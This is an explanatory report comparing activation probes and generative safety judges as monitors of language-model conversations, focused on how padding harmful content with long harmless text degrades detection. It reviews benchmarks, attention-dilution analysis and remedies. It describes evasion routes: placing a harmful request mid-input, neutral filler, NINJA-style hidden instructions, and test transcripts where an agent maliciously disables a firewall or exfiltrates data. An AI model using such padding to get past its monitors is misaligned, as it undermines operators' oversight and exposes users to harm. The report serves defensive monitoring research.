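# Are activation probes more robust to context padding than generative safety judges?

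## What are activation probes, safety judges and context padding?

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually also run a monitor, a second system that checks conversations for harmful use, such as requests for help with malware or chemical weapons. When the monitor flags a conversation, the company can block the answer or pass the conversation on for a closer check. Companies also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) argues that current training methods are not robust enough to rely on alone.

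There are two main ways to build such a monitor. An activation probe is a small classifier that works on the numbers the deployed model computes internally as it processes a conversation. A safety judge is a separate language model that reads the text of the conversation and generates a verdict. Researchers have built and tested both mostly on short text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) makes this point about judges and adds that the inputs they have to check keep getting longer. A harmful request may now take up two lines in a prompt the length of several novels. Which kind of monitor handles such prompts better depends on how each one turns an input into a score.

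### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80), each of which adds something to every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Running the whole input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. At the end of the pass, the model converts the last token's final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

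At each layer, attention heads update every token's vector with a weighted sum of information from other tokens. A head's weights add up to one, so giving more weight to one passage leaves less for the rest. In the models discussed here, attention is also causal, meaning a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The activations on line three of a prompt therefore don't depend on line four. Only the last position has access to the entire input, which is why computations that depend on the full input tend to happen there, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

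### How a probe works

The simplest probe is linear. For the activation x of one token it computes

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation x, and w · x is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its weight. The bias b shifts this sum up or down. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, so a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. We can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

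To train the probe, researchers collect conversations that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the monitored model (the deployed model that the probe will watch) and save the activations. They then adjust w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. Training the probe does not change the monitored model. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) treats this method, logistic regression on the activations of one layer, as the baseline for the field.

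Researchers choose which layers to probe by experiment. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of 80 in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, and Kramár and colleagues also used a layer from the middle of the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic combined the activations of all layers into one vector for the probe, and found that using fewer layers gave consistently worse results.

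The formula gives one score per token, but labels usually apply to a whole conversation, so a probe also needs an aggregation rule, such as taking the mean or the maximum, to combine the token scores into one. Some probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. All probes reuse activations the monitored model has already computed, so running them takes very little extra compute.

### How a judge works

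Judges come in two kinds. One is the guard model, a language model that its developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, for moderation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced this pattern by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Llama Guard's input is a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's or the assistant's side. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", the violated categories follow. Each of the two words is a single token, so the probability of the first token serves as a score.

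Google's guard model outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether a text violates a policy, and *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the formula for turning the probabilities of these answers into a score. In the simplest setting, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model puts 6% on "Yes", 2% on "No" and the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.75. Subtracting the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes" and applying the sigmoid gives the same score. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two logits the margin, and a positive margin means the verdict is unsafe.

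A generative safety judge's score has the same mathematical form as a linear probe's, because a logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's final vector. But the judge uses its own activations, computed while it processes the text to classify it, and takes its score only from the last position. The probe uses the activations of a model that was answering the user, and it can take a score at every token.

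A prompted judge is a general-purpose model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gets its task from instructions alone. In a typical example from *Classifier Context Rot*, a May 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the prompt asks whether a dialogue contains potentially harmful actions by the model, lists categories of harm, includes the transcript, and requires an answer that begins with "true" or "false". Often the operator gets only that word, not a score, so there is no threshold to adjust. *Classifier Context Rot* instead reworded the prompt slightly for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. Getting a score takes more effort. McKenzie and colleagues gave the model two ready-made continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. They did this partly because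 models often refused to answer when asked outright.

Some recent guard models are hard to classify as either probes or judges. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that attaches classification heads to the guard's own network and scores each token as it arrives. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) do much the same in *HaloGuard 2.0*, with a linear head on a small model. These heads resemble probes, but this report counts both systems as judges because they still run a separate language model over the text.

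### Measuring a monitor of rare harm

A monitor that produces a score flags an input when the score is above a threshold. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs that it does not flag. Recall is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. "Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate" is the share of harmful inputs flagged when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

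One per cent is not strict when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful (0.1%) and a monitor catches 90 of them.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 90% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the case in the third row, and the other rows follow by the same arithmetic. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, eleven of every twelve flags fall on an innocent user, because harmless traffic outnumbers harmful traffic a thousand to one.

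Many studies report a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how rare harm is, but both properties are drawbacks for this purpose.

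Suppose that in the same 100,000 conversations, 5% of the harmless ones (questions from security professionals, for example) score higher than every harmful one, and the other 95% score lower than every harmful one. A random harmful conversation then outranks a random harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor flags 999 harmless conversations and no harmful ones. To catch any harmful conversations, the operator has to accept nearly 5,000 false alarms.

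Real monitors are less extreme than that, but they can still have a high AUROC and miss many cases or raise many false alarms at a given threshold. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues preferred had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On test data, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier they tested. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that combines activations with observable signals. It had an AUROC of 0.957, and its recall was 64% at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With 2% of the agents under attack and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it produced about twelve false alerts for every true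 one.

Companies that run monitors in production set strict thresholds that flag little ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, their final system flagged 0.05% of queries. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds with a formula that weights the error rate on harmless traffic ten times as heavily as the error rate on attacks. Looser thresholds make sense where a flag only triggers a second, more careful check.

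### Forms of padding

Context padding is harmless text, or filler, around a harmful passage. Chen and colleagues vary the total length of the padded input from 256 to 32,768 words and place the passage at the start, at the end, or at one of three points between. They took their filler from Wikipedia, tested each piece alone on a set of guard models, and discarded any piece that at least one model flagged. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) pad the assistant's answers instead, either appending a long harmless answer to a harmful one or putting harmless answers both before and after it. Kramár and colleagues build very long prompts out of code repositories, with the harmful request at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last repository.

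Because attention is causal, filler can change the activations on the harmful passage only if it comes before the passage. Each harmful token then also attends to thousands of harmless ones.

Inputs can become padded without anyone intending it. Transcripts of coding agents, which are models that work through long tasks by running commands, often exceed 500,000 tokens, according to *Classifier Context Rot*. A single dangerous command in such a transcript is surrounded by hours of ordinary work. *Classifier Context Rot* imitates this by adding clean coding sessions before, or both before and after, a transcript in which an agent disables a firewall.

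In all these cases, the input gets longer and the harmful passage becomes a smaller share of it. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word input but 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. The weakening of the harm signal as this share shrinks is called dilution, and it can make harm harder to detect separately from any effect of length.

Padding should not change the correct label. A moderation policy classifies an input by whether it contains a harmful request or harmful content, and a request for working malware is still present and answerable when fifty pages of Wikipedia are added. Eiras and colleagues justify their tests by arguing that, because the harmful content remains, the safety status of the answer does not change. Chen and colleagues accordingly score a judge by whether its verdict on the padded text matches the label of the unpadded passage.

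This holds only if the filler has no bearing on the passage. A line such as "our staff should learn to recognise emails like the following" changes what the email is for, so it isn't filler, and a good monitor should respond to it. Some attacks also use a lot of harmless text without being cases of padding. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question into fragments, scatter them as functions through a codebase and ask the model to put them together. No single passage is harmful, so a monitor has to combine the fragments to detect the attack. Padding is harder to distinguish from relevant context in natural documents than with Wikipedia filler, because the surrounding text usually concerns the same project as the passage.

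A fair test of padding also needs long harmless inputs. Without them, a monitor that flagged everything above 10,000 tokens would seem to work, because it would catch every padded attack over that length. The test must also measure recall, since a monitor that never flagged long inputs would raise no false alarms on them but would miss every long attack. AUROC on long inputs may not reveal a loss of recall. If filler lowered the scores of harmful and harmless inputs by the same amount, their ranking would not change, but a threshold tuned on short text would catch fewer attacks. Answering the title question therefore requires measuring how much recall each kind of monitor loses as padding grows and how its false alarm rate changes on long harmless inputs.

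## Why do fine-tuned safety judges miss harm buried in harmless text?

Guard models can be accurate on short text and fail once someone adds a few paragraphs. Eiras and colleagues found this early on with 100 model answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. On the original answers, WildGuard missed one of the 50 harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 missed two. After the researchers appended extra text to each answer, WildGuard called all 100 safe. Miss rates for the four guards they tested were:

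| Guard model | Original answers | Text appended | Text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| HarmBench judge | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

Eiras and colleagues raised the HarmBench judge's miss rate from 0.12 to 0.94 by lengthening the appended text to at least 8,000 characters. This judge, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that comes with a benchmark of the same name, otherwise looks the most robust here.

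The experiment shows that guards are easy to mislead, but it's hard to say how much of the effect is due to dilution, because the added text was a refusal. It opens with an apology for not being able to respond and continues with paragraphs about boundaries, safety and trust. A guard could reasonably classify a harmful answer followed by such a long refusal as a refusal. WildGuard may be especially prone to this, since its developers also trained it to detect refusals. The added text also mentions illegal activity, exploitation and scams, which might be why ShieldGemma caught more harm when text was appended.

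### Recall at 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues avoided the false cue by using neutral Wikipedia text as filler. Their benchmark, SafetyNIAH, is named after the needle-in-a-haystack tests that hide a fact in a long document. The hidden passages come from 17 public moderation benchmarks, whose prompts and answers average between 8 and 272 words. The padded set has 30,400 inputs, 17,600 of them harmful. The researchers tested 13 guard models but list 15 results, because two Qwen3Guard models have a middle verdict, "controversial", and were scored with it counted as unsafe (strict) and as safe (loose).

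Between 256 and 32,768 words, recall fell by 50 points on average. The share of harmless inputs that the guards judged correctly changed by only about one point. The averages cover a wide range:

| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 4,096 words | Recall at 32,768 words | False-alarm rate, 256 → 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% |
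| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 7.9% → 15.0% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 13.7% → 45.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% → 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% → 0.0% |

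WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard, score within three points of each other on short text. At 32,768 words, one still catches two thirds of the harmful passages and the other almost none. A guard's score on short text is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on long text.

Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every guard. NemotronGuard V2 is lowest at 4,096 words and then recovers by eight points. NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 also rise slightly between 16,384 and 32,768 words.

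WildGuard and NemotronGuard V3 have high false-alarm rates on long inputs because they often fail to give a verdict in the required format. At 32,768 words, this happened in 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuard V3's. Chen and colleagues counted each such output as an error, so it became a miss on a harmful input and a false alarm on a harmless one. An operator could instead treat these outputs as flags, which would recover some recall but also flag many harmless long inputs.

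In 11 of the 15 results, however, false alarms fell along with recall, which is what would happen if filler pushed the scores of all inputs towards "safe". ShieldGemma flagged nothing from 16,384 words on. A lower threshold for long inputs would recover some of the lost recall in these cases, but it is unclear how much, because Chen and colleagues report verdicts at each guard's default threshold rather than recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

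The starting false-alarm rates are also far higher than a company would accept on ordinary traffic, partly because the benchmarks include harmless prompts written to look harmful. At the strict thresholds that production systems use, recall would start lower than in the table.

The position of the harmful passage matters more as the input grows. For prompts, guards did better when the passage was at the start or end than in the middle, by 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words. An attacker who can choose the position would therefore put the request in the middle. For answers, the difference reached 18 points, and guards did best at every length when the passage was at the start.

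The kind of filler mattered less. In a smaller test with 800 passages and six guards, Chen and colleagues replaced the English Wikipedia text with other filler. Over the same range of lengths, recall fell by 41 points with real chat logs, 35 with source code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia.

### Dilution or length?

The misses could come from dilution or from length itself. A guard might work badly on inputs longer than its training examples, whatever those inputs contain.

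To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs in which copies of the harmful passage replace the filler. A 100-word passage appears about 328 times in a 32,768-word input. These inputs are as long as the padded ones but contain no harmless text to dilute the harm.

Recall fell from 85% to 68% on these repeats and from 76% to 25% on padded inputs. Length alone therefore lowers recall somewhat, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is due to limits on the context window and poor handling of unfamiliar token positions. But most of the loss appears only when the input contains filler.

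Consistent with this, guards caught 74% of harmful prompts and 84% of harmful answers when the harmful passage made up at least half of the input's words. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 32% and 34%.

The subtraction (51 minus 18) measures dilution only approximately. Some guards may fail on hundreds of copies of the same paragraph because the input is so unusual. But a guard that misses one copy has hundreds more chances to detect the harm, which could hide part of the effect of length. Still, neither complication seems large enough to explain why the gap between the two sets grows from 9 points at 256 words to 42 at 32,768.

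### From attention to verdict

A guard computes its verdict at the last position of the input, so evidence from a passage thousands of tokens earlier has to reach that position through attention. Chen and colleagues traced how this evidence is lost along the way in six guards whose attention weights they could read.

They first measured the share of the last token's attention that went to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers. As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, this share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard, while the share on the filler rose. The share on the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the guard's instructions, fell only slightly. When repeats replaced the filler, attention on harmful text rose slightly.

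On harmful inputs with filler, the average margin between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits shrank in all six guards. In several of them, the margin fell below zero for many inputs, which changes the verdict to "safe". The repeats caused no such shift.

Attention, margin and recall could all fall as length increases without one causing another. Chen and colleagues therefore computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after removing the effect of length. Across 48 data points (six guards at eight lengths), the partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. These figures support the proposed chain but do not prove it. Chen and colleagues pooled different guards and controlled only for length, so some of the correlation may come from certain guards being better at every length.

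The interventions are stronger evidence. In one, the researchers hid parts of the input from the guards. On harmful inputs of at least 8,192 words, the guards flagged 47.8% when they could see everything and 70.2% when the researchers hid all the filler. They flagged 24.0% when the researchers instead hid the harmful passage and left an equally long piece of filler visible. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful passage remains. Because the guards flagged 24.0% of inputs without seeing any harmful text, some of their flags on the full inputs were probably not responses to the harmful passage either.

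In the other intervention, Chen and colleagues changed the attention weights directly. At every length, a few heads, mostly 40% to 70% of the way through the layers, give each token of the harmful passage far more weight than each token of filler. The researchers took the top 5% of heads by this measure and multiplied the last token's attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8, which raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in an equal number of random heads had almost no effect.

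This confirms that attention to the passage affects the verdict, although 6.4 points is well short of the 22 that guards regained when the filler was removed. One likely reason is that the intervention changed only the last token's attention in a few heads. Filler can also change the information that the tokens in between pass on.

The heads mostly predate safety training. Chen and colleagues compared each guard with the general-purpose model its developers had started from, and found that largely the same heads attended most to the passage in both. At 32,768 words, those heads attended to it 1.8 to 5.3 times as much in the guards as the top heads did in the original models. Fine-tuning on short text had amplified an existing ability to pick out relevant passages, but not enough to withstand so much filler.

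### How large a difference does attention need?

A short calculation shows how much would be enough. An attention head computes a score for each token it can draw on. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum over all tokens. Suppose that m of n tokens belong to the harmful passage, and that each of them scores higher than each filler token by a gap D. The share of attention on the passage is then

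share = m·e^D / (m·e^D + (n − m))

The passage holds half of the attention when the two terms in the denominator are equal, that is, when m·e^D = n − m. Solving for the gap gives

D = ln((n − m)/m)

For a 50-token passage in a 256-token input, (256 − 50)/50 is about 4.1, so a gap of 1.4 is enough. In a 32,000-token input, (32,000 − 50)/50 is 639, so the gap has to be about 6.5. Each harmful token must then have 639 times the weight of a filler token, up from about four times in the shorter input.

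If the gap stays the same while the input grows, the 50-token passage loses attention as follows:

| Gap D | Share at 256 tokens | Share at 4,000 tokens | Share at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 50% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 83% | 20% | 3.0% |
| 6.5 | 99% | 89% | 51% |

On short inputs, a gap of 3 works about as well as a gap of 6.5, because the passage dominates either way. Training on short text therefore does little to widen a guard's gap, and the smaller gap becomes a problem only on long inputs.

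General work on long inputs describes the same relation. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a single relevant token among N needs a score about ln(N) above the rest to hold half the attention. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that to guarantee a target token a fixed share of attention whatever the other tokens are, the gap between its score and theirs has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

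In real guards, the harmful passage loses less attention than the first row of the table suggests. At a gap of 1.4, its share of the attention falls by a factor of almost 80, whereas Chen and colleagues measured factors of 3 to 5. The heads that pick out the passage have much larger gaps than the average head. The guard's instructions also keep a fairly steady share of the attention at every length, which reduces the effect of extra filler.

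The type of filler also matters. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, extended the calculation to a mix of unrelated passages and passages on the same topic as the target. The related passages score almost as high as the target, so a few of them take most of the attention. In their example with 100 other passages, making ten of them related cuts attention on the target by 76%. They also tested question answering on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found a similar pattern in accuracy. In one setting, 58% of the total accuracy loss came from the first tenth of related text.

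Chen and colleagues found that guards caught 2 to 4 points more when the filler was Wikipedia text similar to the harmful passage than when it was random, the opposite of what the question-answering results would suggest. The difference may come from the task. To answer a question, a model has to find the one passage that contains the answer. A guard only has to conclude that something is unsafe, and attention to a harmless article about explosives may also push it toward that conclusion, an effect Chen and colleagues call priming.

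A guard that reasons before its verdict can search the input step by step, but Bansal and colleagues explain why this often fails to make up for weak attention. Each new reasoning token uses the same attention mechanism, so the share of the harmful passage's signal it can carry is limited by the share of attention it pays to that passage. Reasoning helps if some step finds the passage and restates it, because the restatement is close to the verdict and free of filler. In their experiments, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters had to find a single faulty line in a code repository or an error in a log of bank transactions. Reasoning improved accuracy on short inputs but made almost no difference on long ones.

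Results for guards that reason are mixed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GuardReasoner's recall fell from 88% to 45% and NemotronReasoning's from 77% to 15%. But gpt-oss-safeguard, the most robust guard, is also built on a reasoning model, so reasoning alone doesn't explain its robustness.

### Retrieved documents as natural padding

Many applications add text to a user's question before the model receives it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt. If a guard checks the whole prompt, these documents act as padding around a harmful question, even though nobody meant them as an attack.

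*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added the five best-matching Wikipedia extracts to each of 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks. It compared verdicts with and without the extracts for three versions of Llama Guard and for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, prompted to act as guards. On average, 10.9% of the verdicts on questions flipped. About 72% of the flips went from right to wrong, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24% of its verdicts flipping, about nine in ten of them from right to wrong.

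The researchers also had the guards check 54,179 responses from eight models. They kept each response the same and changed only whether the question attached to it came with documents. 8.4% of verdicts flipped. The researchers labelled 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong.

These losses are much smaller than those at 32,768 words, as expected with only a few extracts. But they don't grow with the amount of text as they would if dilution were the cause. Adding one document caused most of the flips, and increasing the number to ten caused few more. She and colleagues conclude that length is probably not the main cause.

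The guards instead seem biased towards "safe" when encyclopedic text is present. Adding such text to 1,569 harmless questions that look harmful flipped about 14% of verdicts. Two thirds of those flips were from "unsafe" to "safe", so false alarms fell overall. A guard may have learned to associate informative prose with harmless content, or it may default to "safe" when the input is complicated. Either would explain why one document is enough to make it miss harm.

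Dilution probably still contributes. As the number of documents increased from one to ten, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4. That range of lengths was also narrow. Chen and colleagues used inputs far longer than ten extracts, and their repeats show that recall mostly holds up when the extra text is not harmless. Both findings fit a guard that shifts towards "safe" when any ordinary prose is added and then loses more of the harm signal as more is added.

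She et al. raised the reasoning effort of the larger gpt-oss model, but this reduced flips by only about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guards in the prompt to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five guards on questions and for all five on answers. On questions, however, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong for four of the five guards. If the application knows which part of the prompt came from the user, it is simpler to send the guard only that part. This doesn't help when users paste in the long text themselves, or when the documents could be harmful too.

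### Splitting the input

If the guard misses harm because the harmful passage makes up too little of the input, showing it less text at a time should help. Chen and colleagues call this chunked detection. The system cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each piece, and flags the whole input if the guard flags any piece. A 128-word piece has roughly 170 tokens. By the calculation above, a gap of 0.9 is enough for a 50-token passage in that piece to hold half the attention, however long the full input is.

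The researchers tuned the size of the pieces to the length of the input, separately for prompts and answers. They ran the guard on the full input first and split the input only if the guard judged it "safe". They measured F1, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flags that are correct. Splitting raised F1 on the padded test set from 65 to 82, averaged over six guards. Without splitting, F1 dropped from 83 at 256 words to 40 at 32,768, while with splitting it was between 79 and 85 at both lengths.

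Splitting also helped against a published attack called NINJA, which hides harmful instructions in harmless text written by a language model. The six guards caught 65% of these attacks without splitting and 81% with it. The less robust guards improved, but PolyGuard, already one of the more robust, did not improve on average across five benchmarks.

The full procedure requires a moderate amount of computation. On inputs of 32,768 words, it processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single check because it runs the guard on both the full input and the pieces, each with its own copy of the guard's instructions.

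False alarms are the larger problem, because a harmless input gets through only if the guard clears every piece. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, a harmless input of 64 pieces has a 1 − 0.99^64 = 47% chance of raising a false alarm. To reduce that chance to 1%, the guard would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless piece in 6,400. The same arithmetic applies to a probe that takes the maximum score over many tokens.

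In tests by Chen and colleagues, the false alarm rate on 32,768-word inputs was 35% when they were split into 64 pieces of 512 words and 75% when they were split into 512 pieces of 64 words. The rate for unsplit 256-word inputs was 14%. False alarms grow more slowly than the formula predicts because the pieces are not independent. They could grow faster in practice, because the researchers' screening left the filler unusually clean, while ordinary documents contain medical, legal and news passages that look more harmful out of context.

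Over all lengths, splitting raised the false-alarm rate from 17% to 29%. F1 doesn't reflect much of this increase because more than half of the inputs in the padded set are harmful, so the share of flags that are correct barely changes. If one input in a thousand were harmful, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct with or without splitting, and splitting would give the operator over two thirds more false alarms to handle.

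### Sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the input whole and changes the guard. Attention-head sharpening divides the attention scores by a number below one in the heads that pick out harmful passages, which widens the gaps between scores. Dividing by 0.5, for instance, doubles a gap of 3 to 6. For a 50-token passage in a 32,000-token input, this raises the passage's share of attention from 3% to 39%.

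Sharpening needs no retraining and no knowledge of where the harmful passage is, but it works only on models whose internals the operator can change. It uses fewer tokens than splitting, at most 1.8 times as many as a single check, and raises the false-alarm rate less, from 17% to 22% on the padded set. But at 32,768 words, its best setting reached an F1 of only 56, compared with 78 for the best way of splitting and 40 for the untreated guards. This partial recovery fits the earlier intervention, in which making a few heads attend more to the passage also recovered only part of the loss.

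Sharpening also depends on the relevant attention heads already scoring the harmful passage above the filler. In a head that scores some filler higher, sharpening gives that filler more weight relative to the passage.

A more thorough fix would replace softmax itself. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) scales the attention scores according to the length of the input, so the gaps between them widen as text is added. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, whereas under softmax every extra token takes a little attention from the rest. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, the paper's model recalled the right items 95% of the time in sequences of 65,000. Both methods have improved language modelling and retrieval, but neither has been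 shown to improve safety judges. Nakanishi found that existing models can gain part of the benefit by switching to Scalable-Softmax during or after pretraining, which matters because guards are usually fine-tuned from existing models.

### Combining the pieces more carefully

Splitting an input into pieces and flagging it if any piece looks harmful ignores how the pieces relate. A document could be flagged because one paragraph quotes an extremist pamphlet, even if the next paragraph condemns the pamphlet. Splitting can also miss a harmful request that is divided between two pieces, or one that an attacker scatters in fragments, as in the codebase attacks that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

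*RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) also scores segments separately but combines the scores differently. A parser first identifies how the segments of a long answer relate, for example that one elaborates on another. The method then merges the guard's segment scores step by step along this structure into one probability for the whole text. The guard needs no further training. Across several guards and benchmarks, the method improved detection on long text and significantly reduced false alarms.

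## Do the strongest prompted judges also miss harm in long inputs?

*Classifier Context Rot* tested three leading commercial models as prompted judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three missed dangerous actions more often when the transcripts were longer. These models have advantages that might help them cope with padding that defeats a guard model. They accept more than 800,000 tokens at once, can reason before they answer and are more capable than the guards that Chen and colleagues tested, which have at most 20 billion parameters and were trained mainly on short text.

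### Two tests built from coding sessions

Both tests use real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as filler. The inserted-command test takes a harmless session and adds a malicious command to one the agent was already running. The added command either sends the user's data to an outside address or downloads a script and runs it. The harm is obvious to anyone who reads that line, so the test mostly measures whether the judge finds the line.

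The firewall test uses padded transcripts of an agent maliciously disabling a firewall, taken from a benchmark called MonitorBench. This test is harder because the judge has to find the action and also work out that it was not a legitimate part of the job.

The prompt resembles one that Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact. The list of harms comes before the transcript and the guidance on legitimate activity comes after it, so by the end of a long session the list is hundreds of thousands of tokens back.

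The researchers kept each judge's false alarm rate on clean transcripts below 2% but did not measure the exact rates. One judge might flag 1.9% of clean transcripts and another 0.2%, and the first would then catch more attacks only because it flags transcripts more readily. The researchers therefore consider comparisons of one judge across input lengths more reliable than comparisons between judges, and their results don't support ranking the three.

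Yes-or-no answers also hide how close a miss was, so these tests can't show how many misses a lower threshold would recover.

### Detection after 800,000 tokens

In the firewall test, the judges missed the attack 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as on the original transcripts. The resulting miss rate depends on the starting rate. A judge that misses the attack in 2% of the original transcripts would miss it in 4% after a doubling and 60% after a thirtyfold rise. Every judge missed some attacks at this length, and none of the three judges in the inserted-command test caught every command in the longer sessions.

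By the attention calculation used for guards, a 100-token command holds half of a head's attention only if its tokens' attention scores exceed the filler's by about 4.6 in a 10,000-token transcript, and by about 9 in an 800,000-token one. It is hard for outsiders to check whether diluted attention is why commercial models miss harm in long inputs, because the developers don't publish the attention weights.

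Length alone could also make judges perform worse, as it did to a lesser extent with guards. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, found that models perform worse on longer inputs even in very simple tasks, such as copying a series of repeated words. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all relevant information perfectly. A judge could therefore find the dangerous command in a long input and still misjudge it.

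### Position and reasoning

The judges did worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the padded input. In the firewall test, a judge without extended thinking detected only 5% of attacks with 500,000 tokens of padding before the transcript and 100,000 after it. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also detected fewer attacks than it did without padding, but the drop was much smaller. The inserted-command test showed the same pattern, and position affected the judge without extended thinking more.

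More reasoning usually raised recall, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the padding came before the firewall transcript, and Opus 4.6 did not use the larger budget. Reasoning helped these judges more than it helped the guard models, perhaps because a capable model is more likely to find the suspicious step and restate it before the verdict.

### A fixed number of harmful sentences

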